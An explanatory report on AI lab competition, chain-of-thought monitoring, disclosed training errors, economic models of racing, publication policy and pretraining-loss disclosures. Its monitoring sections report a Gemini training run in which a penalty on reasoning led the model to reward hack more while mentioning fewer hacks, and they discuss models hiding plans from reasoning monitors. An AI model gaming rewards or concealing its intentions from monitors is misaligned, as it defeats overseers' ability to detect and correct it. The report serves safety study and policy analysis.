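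In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each opened some of their safety work to outside organisations that don't sell competing models. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed an OpenAI report on a training error. Such reviewers are less of a commercial threat than rivals, but the company still decides much of what they may see.

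### The joint paper on written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, which a person or another model can check for signs of a plan to misbehave. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that this way of monitoring models was valuable but might not last. They acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect this monitoring.

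The labs gave up very little by taking part. Their researchers shared a diagnosis and recommendations, but the paper did not bind any company or disclose any lab's training recipe. Information about each lab's own practice was harder to get. In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it did not train its models against their written reasoning, while Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had not said whether they did. Anthropic said whether it did for some models, but not in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

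Follow-up research in 2026 was more useful to rivals. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of how well models can change their written reasoning on request. Most did badly, which is reassuring, because a model that cannot control its written reasoning will struggle to hide a plan in it. Other people could then run the test on other companies' models, and this revealed a possible weakness in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out that the model had unusually strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody had known this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

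By September, some of the joint paper's co-authors were arguing about OpenAI's newest model, Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said the model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's Pachocki, a co-author of the joint paper, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Competition could plausibly cause such a race, because a model that can solve hard problems without writing out its steps can answer faster and at lower cost, and a lab that insists on readable reasoning may lose customers to one that does not. The joint paper had asked developers to report on how well their models can be monitored. Constantin notes that under the European Union's code of practice, this report goes to the EU's AI Office.

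In November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that as models became more intelligent, their reasoning would become harder to use for monitoring them. Models with lower pretraining loss were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over the reasoning they did write. OpenAI called these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. But the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion after testing unreleased models itself. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

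### Google publishes a training error

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Because the penalty also applied to the reasoning, the model could avoid it by not mentioning the shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the case as a reason not to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

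Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty could reach the model's reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention a smaller share of its hacks.

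If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, even though the model was hacking more.

Rivals can use this result without learning how to build Gemini. They can check whether their own scoring systems have access to a model's reasoning and compare a model's admissions with what its solutions contain. The figures come from one small run, so a larger model might not respond to the same degree.

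In some of its training, OpenAI accidentally let the models that graded answers see the reasoning behind them. OpenAI found little sign that this had made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to graders in about 8% of training episodes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic, and it significantly reduced confidence that the model's reasoning was a reliable guide to its intentions.

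The mistake happened again at Anthropic, which suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough to prevent it. OpenAI found its error with the help of an automated system, and a description of how to build one might help rivals more than another warning. Google risked less than the other two by disclosing its mistake, because its figures came from an experimental run, while theirs concerned models that people were using.

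## A formal model of why competing labs go faster than they would together

A lab that hurries bears only part of the danger, and it may also win customers from its competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a model to compare these two reasons for speed. In the model, three competing labs get through a dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that served their own joint interest.

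### The takeoff period

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can do all of a lab's machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts in every scientific field. Each lab chooses a research share at the start and keeps it throughout. It puts 5% of its compute into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs choose. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. Better models also speed up research, so by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. A lab with a research share of 50% finishes in 18 months. If it halves that share, it finishes only 4.1 months later, because it has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

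The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already. As Gan explains in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), some of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use and grows with every month of use. The rest comes from training a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later hazard of both kinds to about 36% of what it would have been.

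The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Gan assumes that three labs racing at full speed face a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of 1.39.

When labs delay, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer exposed to the danger at that level. The value of a month, V, is the net hazard that one more month of delay avoids if every lab waits. At a research share of 50%, V is 8.3%, so one month's delay would lower H by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. In the main version of the model, V shrinks as labs slow down, because the extra safety knowledge has already removed much of the danger.

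### When to stop slowing down

If the takeoff period ends safely, each lab has a business worth B. One lab also wins a commercial prize, Π, which stands for leadership of the market. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of this for everyone. Each lab therefore tries to maximise

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe. The second discounts money that arrives later, where T is the month in which the lab finishes and r is the discount rate of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. The third is what the lab can expect to own, where p is its chance of winning the prize.

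A number called κ (kappa) sets how much finishing early improves that chance. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

Suppose a common rule makes all the labs wait one more month. Cutting cumulative hazard by 1% raises the probability of survival by about 1% of its current value, so the month is worth V to the labs. It costs them r, because they all get paid later. Nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. Waiting pays as long as V is larger than r, so the best common rule slows the labs until

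V = r

If one of N labs waits alone, its delay avoids only V/N, because its own work causes only 1/N of the total hazard. It still loses r, and it also falls behind in the contest. With three evenly matched labs, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times each lab's basic business, B, so the lab expects to own 2B. The lower chance of winning reduces that by 0.05B, or 2.5%.

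The general formula for this loss is κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, Π/(Π + NB). The lab stops slowing down when V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Labs under a common rule keep slowing down until another month would avoid only 0.25% of hazard, whereas competing labs stop slowing down when another month would still avoid 33 times as much.

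### Separating the two reasons for speed

The two stopping points are 8 percentage points apart. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 points. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it causes, so waiting another month has to avoid three times as much hazard before the lab will do it. The contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5 points. This part of the race gains the industry nothing, because each lab's chance of winning stays the same if they all finish a month earlier.

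The table shows what happens when Gan removes each reason for speed. The 37-month figure is a calculation from his formula for finishing dates.

| Situation | V at which labs stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
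| Race with no reward for finishing early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest depends on which change Gan makes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 points, which is 91% of the 69 points that a common rule would remove. If Gan first makes each lab count all of its own hazard, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the 69 points. The average over the two orders is 65%.

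The order matters because each reason multiplies the effect of the other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. If either reason were removed, labs would put less than 4% of their compute into research.

The 69-month timeline is not a realistic plan. Labs can finish with a research share of 0.06% only because their compute keeps doubling, growing about 2,900-fold over that time. Investors would be unlikely to pay for that growth if the labs used almost none of the compute for research. Foreign rivals would also have nearly six years to catch up.

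Gan therefore also calculates the best common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months, roughly how long his main source thinks a foreign rival would need to catch up. Under that rule, labs would put 7.7% of their compute into research and finish in 30 months, with a 47% probability of catastrophe. This reduction from 75% to 47% is a better guide to what a common rule could achieve than the reduction to 6%.

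### One lab slowing alone

If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06% by itself, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The proportion is similar for milder restraint. A lab that cuts its share to 10% by itself achieves 30% of the reduction that a common limit of 10% would.

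The rivals slow down at all because each gains less from a longer lead once one competitor drops out. Each of the remaining two already has about an even chance of winning, and an extra month's lead increases what it can expect to own by about 2.3%, down from 2.5%.

How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize. When labs start level and one slows slightly, its rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N−2) and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's main case has three labs and a Π/B of 3, exactly on the dividing line, so a small slowdown produces no response. Nobody has measured the real prize, so the model cannot settle whether rivals would slow down or speed up if one lab slowed slightly.

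### More safety research

In the model, safety research lowers the danger, but labs respond by going faster. If a rule raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would increase their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could, and leave nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, it would be 4%.

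Gan gets a similar result when safety research becomes more productive. If it became 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But speed would then be less dangerous, so the labs would raise their research share to 61% and the probability would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

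Most of the benefit of better safety methods therefore remains, which is a reason to share them with rivals. The result also suggests a limit to measures that don't restrict speed, such as the safety audits in the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. In the model, the only other change that slows labs as much as a common rule is for every lab to publish all its capability findings at once.

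### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% for the race are assumptions. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of policy proposals, which gave them only "for the sake of example" and expressed high uncertainty. The model itself produces the figures for a common rule and for the cases in between.

The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan set κ so that racing labs would choose it. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever part of that share the discount rate and the hazard externality cannot explain. If real labs put half their compute into research for another reason, such as believing that the danger is much lower than 75%, Gan would still be attributing their choice to the prize.

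The true research share may be higher than 50%. Another companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), uses Anthropic's stock-market filing to show that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest included free users, internal work and research. The 50% assumption makes little difference, however. When Gan fits the race to a research share of 25% instead, the probability of catastrophe is 66%, and with a share of 75% it is 79%. In both cases, removing the contest first still closes about nine-tenths of the gap.

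The assumed level of danger matters much more. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which was one forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule would cut the probability to 3.8%, with a research share of 0.72%. By Gan's formula, labs would take about 48 months to finish. Competing labs would stop slowing down when another month avoided 1.7% of hazard, about seven times the level under a common rule. The contest would explain 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, an average of 44%.

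That average probably understates the competition. To keep the labs' research share at 50% when the danger is lower, Gan has to reduce κ to about 0.01. At that value, a one-year lead would improve a lab's odds by only about 12%, which is hard to believe in an industry where a flagship model may last four months. If κ stayed at 0.075, the labs would want to put more than half their compute into research.

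When the assumed probability falls below about 12%, the model can explain the race without a prize. At 10%, another month of delay would avoid only 0.63% of hazard, but three labs with nothing to win by finishing early would wait only if the delay avoided at least 0.75%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. If the people who run the labs share that estimate, removing the prize would not make them go slower than they do now.

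The calibration also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. A month's delay brings a benefit of about 11 points from extra safety knowledge whether takeoff lasts 18 months or nine, but exposure cancels 2.6 of those points in the 18-month case and 6.4 in the nine-month case. In the nine-month case, a lab whose rivals choose 50% does best either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can, so no value of κ makes all three settle at 50%.

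This is a serious weakness, because the forecasts that Gan cites put the median takeoff period at 9 to 18 months. However, if he keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs race even harder when takeoff is short, with a research share of 95%. Removing the contest first still closes more than 90% of the gap. The conclusion that competition speeds labs up therefore doesn't depend on a fairly slow takeoff, although the comparison of 18 months with 69 does.

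The model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during the takeoff period. With four labs, each spends 95% of its compute on research and 5% on safety, leaving none to serve customers. Real labs need that income to pay for their chips, which must limit their research to some extent. The model also keeps the safety share fixed, whereas a real lab under pressure could cut its safety work to go faster.

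### More competitors

In Gan's main version of the model, adding labs makes each one race harder, because there are more rivals to take customers from and each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard it causes. Two labs would choose a research share of 11%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53%. Three labs would choose 50%, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, and four would choose 95%, with an 81% probability.

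These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger of its own if research shares stay the same. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Each lab may then slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total danger still increased in every case he calculated, up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which safety effort can change. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

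Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they race even though each expects to be worse off if AGI arrives. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. They may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone but see no point in stopping alone.

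Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but does not always make it more dangerous. With few firms, the extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on compute could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. They are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company, because rivals in their model should slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution.

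Economists disagree about whether more competitors always mean more danger. In an earlier model, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) found that additional players made everyone less reckless, and that the main danger came from having at least two. The case for merging five labs into three is therefore weaker than the case for a rule that binds all of them.

### Labs that can react to one another

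In Gan's model, labs choose their speed once and never change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while watching each other. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of a steadily improving level of safety. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm would do better to pause.

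This is the most important challenge to Gan's result. A 75% chance of catastrophe might itself persuade labs to slow down if they could see and respond to each other's moves. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that, in a related model where stopping is permanent, two firms may never stop if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped.

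Real competitors are also rarely level, unlike the racing labs in Gan's model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's last move. A game cannot reproduce the pressures on a company, but the result suggests that a lab that is behind may be harder to restrain than the leader.

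Being behind can also have advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the benefits of moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, but firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. Gan's model leaves out this reason to wait, which is stronger the more a lab can learn from what its rivals release.

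## What full publication would do to the race

In Gan's model, labs race because each can get ahead of the others and because each counts only part of the danger it causes. Gan shows that publication could remove both reasons. If every lab published every capability finding at once, the labs would voluntarily choose the slow pace that would otherwise require a common rule.

Gan calls this arrangement open source in its ideal form. All the labs work from one shared body of knowledge, which grows at a rate set by the average of their research shares, and they all finish in the same month. A lab that does more research brings forward every lab's finishing date, so the labs no longer compete for the prize. With three labs, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it, however much research it does.

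The hazard externality disappears because a lab that delays itself also delays its rivals. When three labs work separately, one that waits a month avoids only a third of V, the hazard that a month's delay by the whole industry would avoid. When they share everything, a lab that cuts its research enough to finish a month later delays its rivals by a month too, so it avoids all of V. Waiting still costs it only r, the discount on money that arrives a month later. It keeps slowing down until V = r, the same stopping point as under a common rule. The average research share and the probability of catastrophe therefore fall to their levels under that rule, 0.06% and 6%.

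The result determines only the average research share. One lab could do all the research while the other two did none, because Gan assumes that contributing has no downside for a lab except its effect on speed. Real labs would often prefer to use their compute for customers and rely on their rivals' published research.

### Delays, secrets and foreign readers

Real publication comes with delays, and a delay brings back part of the contest. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a lab holds a finding back for six months, as DeepMind reportedly does with some papers, and that this gives it a full six-month lead. At Gan's κ of 0.075 a month, the lead multiplies the lab's odds against each rival by e^(6 × 0.075), or about 1.57. The lab's chance of the prize against two level rivals is then

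1.57 / (1.57 + 1 + 1) ≈ 44%

compared with 33% if all three were level. Because Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times a lab's basic business, what the lab can expect to own rises by about 16%. A one-month delay would raise its chance only to 35%.

Embargoing one paper would rarely give a lab a six-month lead, because rivals may make the same discovery or hire someone who knows about it. But a lab that publishes immediately also keeps some advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying an idea and putting it to use takes time and effort.

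Imperfect publication could still slow the race considerably. If it halved the effect of each month's lead on a lab's odds, Gan's figures suggest that racing labs would cut their research share from 50% to 8%. They would finish in 29 months instead of 18, with a 49% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. The best common rule that delays the finish by at most a year does only slightly better, at 47%.

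Secret research is a harder problem than delay. If two labs publish everything, the third can use their findings, add its own unpublished ones and pull ahead. Establishing that a lab has held nothing back is also much harder than reading what it has published. Gan does not claim that labs would stay open without enforcement.

The model leaves out foreign labs, which could also read the published findings. A foreign lab that published everything would join the arrangement, but one that published nothing would have the same advantage as a domestic lab with a secret project, and domestic law could do little about it. Sharing only among domestic labs would require some way to keep the findings from everyone else.

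Labs with equal knowledge would still differ in other respects. Every lab in Gan's model has the same compute, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had nearly three times as much as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Bostrom expects compute and data to be the main remaining differences between developers who share their algorithms. A lab with more chips could still finish first, so labs would shift some of their competition from ideas to data centres.

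Gan also assumes that sharing research doesn't speed it up. In the model, three labs that each put half their compute into research take 18 months whether they share everything or nothing, as if they all made the same discoveries. If their work didn't overlap at all, sharing would triple the research each could draw on. By Gan's formula for finishing dates, they would then finish in about 12.5 months while still putting half their compute into research. Labs racing mainly to beat one another would respond by doing less research, but labs that kept up their research for other reasons, such as a belief that the danger was small, would finish sooner.

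A rule that forced labs to publish might also weaken their reasons to invest. Bostrom cites an old argument in economics that firms spend less on research when they cannot keep the profits from it. But openness prevents duplicated work, and firms still do some research to keep their skills up to date. Bostrom therefore cannot say whether such a rule would speed up progress or slow it down, though he thinks one lab choosing to be more open would probably speed it up.

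### How a lead can make a lab safer

Gan's result depends on abolishing leads, but Bostrom thinks a lead can be useful because it gives a careful lab time to stop. Suppose a lab has built a very powerful AI system and needs another six months to design, build and test the controls. A lab that is a year ahead can take those months and still be first. If openness has cut its lead to a few weeks, a less careful team will overtake it. A lab with a narrow lead is also more likely to fall behind if it uses a safety measure that weakens its system, such as one that makes the system run a hundred times slower. The more teams there are near the frontier, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

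Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a lab that stops. In Gan's ideal case, the lab falls no further behind because its rivals keep publishing and it can use whatever they find. Bostrom's pause comes at the very end, when the first team to finish may gain lasting control over what happens next, so reading that team's papers afterwards would not help a lab that had paused.

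An earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows how badly a race between equals could go. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

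When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader considers only the runner-up. If it leads by Δ in capability, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, so a team with a small lead chooses a low safety level. If publication made all the teams exactly equal in capability, Δ would be zero, the winner would take no precautions, and disaster would be certain.

Gan's result is the opposite because Gan's model holds each lab's safety spending fixed. Once all findings are public, Gan's labs cannot get ahead, but teams in the older model still can by cutting precautions. A real lab using published methods can likewise release its model a month early by skipping a month of tests. Full publication would therefore be much safer if it came with a binding minimum for safety testing.

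Bostrom mentions other effects that neither model includes. Labs that use the same code may all end up with the same flaw, though outsiders who can see the code may find flaws the developers missed. Openness can also build goodwill. A lab that expects to share in the benefits of a rival's success has less reason to put speed before safety, which would mean a lower e in the older model.

Publishing a method many years before AI becomes dangerous does little harm, because the method would probably have spread by then anyway. A lab could be open at first and become secretive later, but its early openness would then not show rivals that it meant to share the eventual benefits.

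### Knowing where rivals stand

Publishing a finding is different from revealing one's position in the race. A lab can publish a training method without saying how good its unreleased model is, or report a test score without explaining how it achieved that score. Other labs can use the method to catch up, but they can learn from the score only how far behind they are.

Armstrong and colleagues studied the effect of revealing positions. In their model, teams learn about capabilities but never about methods. The table applies their formulas to three teams.

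| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, high enmity (µ = 3, e = 1) | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| Capability matters less, lower enmity (µ = 1, e = 0.5) | 33% | 63% | 53% |

The percentages are probabilities of disaster. Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, but a real lab usually has some idea of its own strength, so the last two columns are more useful to compare. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts precautions if a rival is close behind. Which is worse depends on the conditions.

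In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the weaker of two states has some chance of winning. In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. The second effect is larger only when a small advantage nearly settles the outcome.

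In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulated example, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when their measure of decisiveness passes 6. At that level, a state that dropped all its precautions would win 99.8% of the time against an equally capable state that kept all of its own. With Gan's κ, a lab would need an 80-month head start to get the same odds. If κ is even roughly right, the AI race is far less decisive than that, and labs would probably be safer if they knew one another's positions. This is weak evidence, however, because Gan chose κ to fit an assumed research share.

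The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe give mixed evidence on whether openness eases a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union four. Secrecy seems to have made that race worse, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew the truth. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the United States was narrowly behind, which spurred the government to give new priority to a satellite programme it had neglected.

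When competitors can respond to each other, information also lets them catch a rival that breaks a promise to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh examine two firms that hold back together, each moving only as fast as safety improves. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, when the other releases its model, and until then a firm can secretly go at full speed. If safety improves at half the firms' top speed, a six-month delay lets a cheating firm build a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but it cannot catch up.

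Whatever the length of the delay, the firms will not hold back together if the danger is low, but they can if it is high enough. Between these extremes, restraint lasts only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator. That would not require them to publish any methods.

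A lab can also share findings selectively in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the pact. Publication cannot be traded for restraint in this way, because it gives the discoveries even to competitors that have promised nothing.

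### How closely open models follow

Secrecy has not given the closed labs a very long lead over models anyone can download. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap at three months on its general capability index. Its estimate for the first five months of 2026 was four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The change is too small to show a trend.

The gap in cyberattack skills is somewhat wider. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Its earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a figure of six to seven months. All these figures compare released models, so a closed lab with a stronger unreleased model would be further ahead.

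Open weights do not reveal how the developer trained the model, so they do not create the shared knowledge that Gan describes. They can still affect the race by limiting what the leader can charge. If free models cut the prize from three times the size of a lab's basic business to the same size, labs in Gan's model would lower their research share from 50% to about 8%. But free models also give the leader less time to earn back its costs, which could make each month of lead matter more. If κ doubled and the prize stayed the same, labs would raise their research share to 95%. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

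Followers can also copy a closed model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They need neither a paper nor the weights, so a lab that publishes nothing still lets followers learn from its model when it sells access. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft.

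The short gap does not prove that Chinese labs copied, since their own research and other labs' papers would also narrow it. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions even on models developed independently.

Nobody outside a lab can distil a model that the lab keeps to itself, so the threat of copying gives labs a reason to use their best models internally for longer before selling them. That would lengthen the delay during which, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can cheat without its rival noticing.

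In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who had advised the Biden White House, worried that scientists would lose access to Chinese models, which they can study and modify more freely than closed ones. OpenAI, which has released an open model, said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework, but did not explain how it would work.

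The critics are right that both companies would gain from restrictions on free competitors, but Amodei could still be right, and later evidence supports the concern about misuse. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, the successor to the model AISI had tested, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A model several months behind the frontier can evidently still do harm, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

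Whittlestone and Ovadya proposed in 2019 that established procedures should govern decisions to withhold research, partly so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Such a procedure would have to treat model weights and papers differently, because an attacker can use a downloaded model almost immediately, while someone who reads about a training method still needs the chips, data and staff to build a model with it.

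## Publishing figures on training progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own loss curve. Neither company explained how it had trained these models, so rivals learned more about each lab's competitive position than about its methods.

Pachocki, who wrote OpenAI's article, wants developers to compare models by pretraining loss and to use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki thought those standards were needed urgently enough to justify what competitors would learn from the figures.

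### What the numbers mean

Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is

L = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Since e^(−0.77) is about 0.46, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 46%. The table converts OpenAI's figures the same way. Those figures come from Pachocki's article and from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange.

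| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 per token lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so it assigns a typical 100-token passage about 18 times (e^2.9) the probability that GPT-6.2 Astra does.

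The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's private code, which the model should never have seen. A model could memorise a public text during training and then predict it perfectly. OpenAI's staff relied on this test long before they published any results. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation about that model, an employee jokes that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

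Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary benchmarks partly because models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, whereas loss can keep falling. A lab can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an early warning of a stronger model. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low loss can go. It cannot reach zero, because no model can always predict which word or variable name a programmer will choose next.

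### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, the evaluation group that had assessed Anthropic's research. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in the trend in February 2026. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one, even though their fit leaves out the unreleased model. According to 机器之心, METR put the speed-up at four to ten times and saw no matching acceleration in general capability scores.

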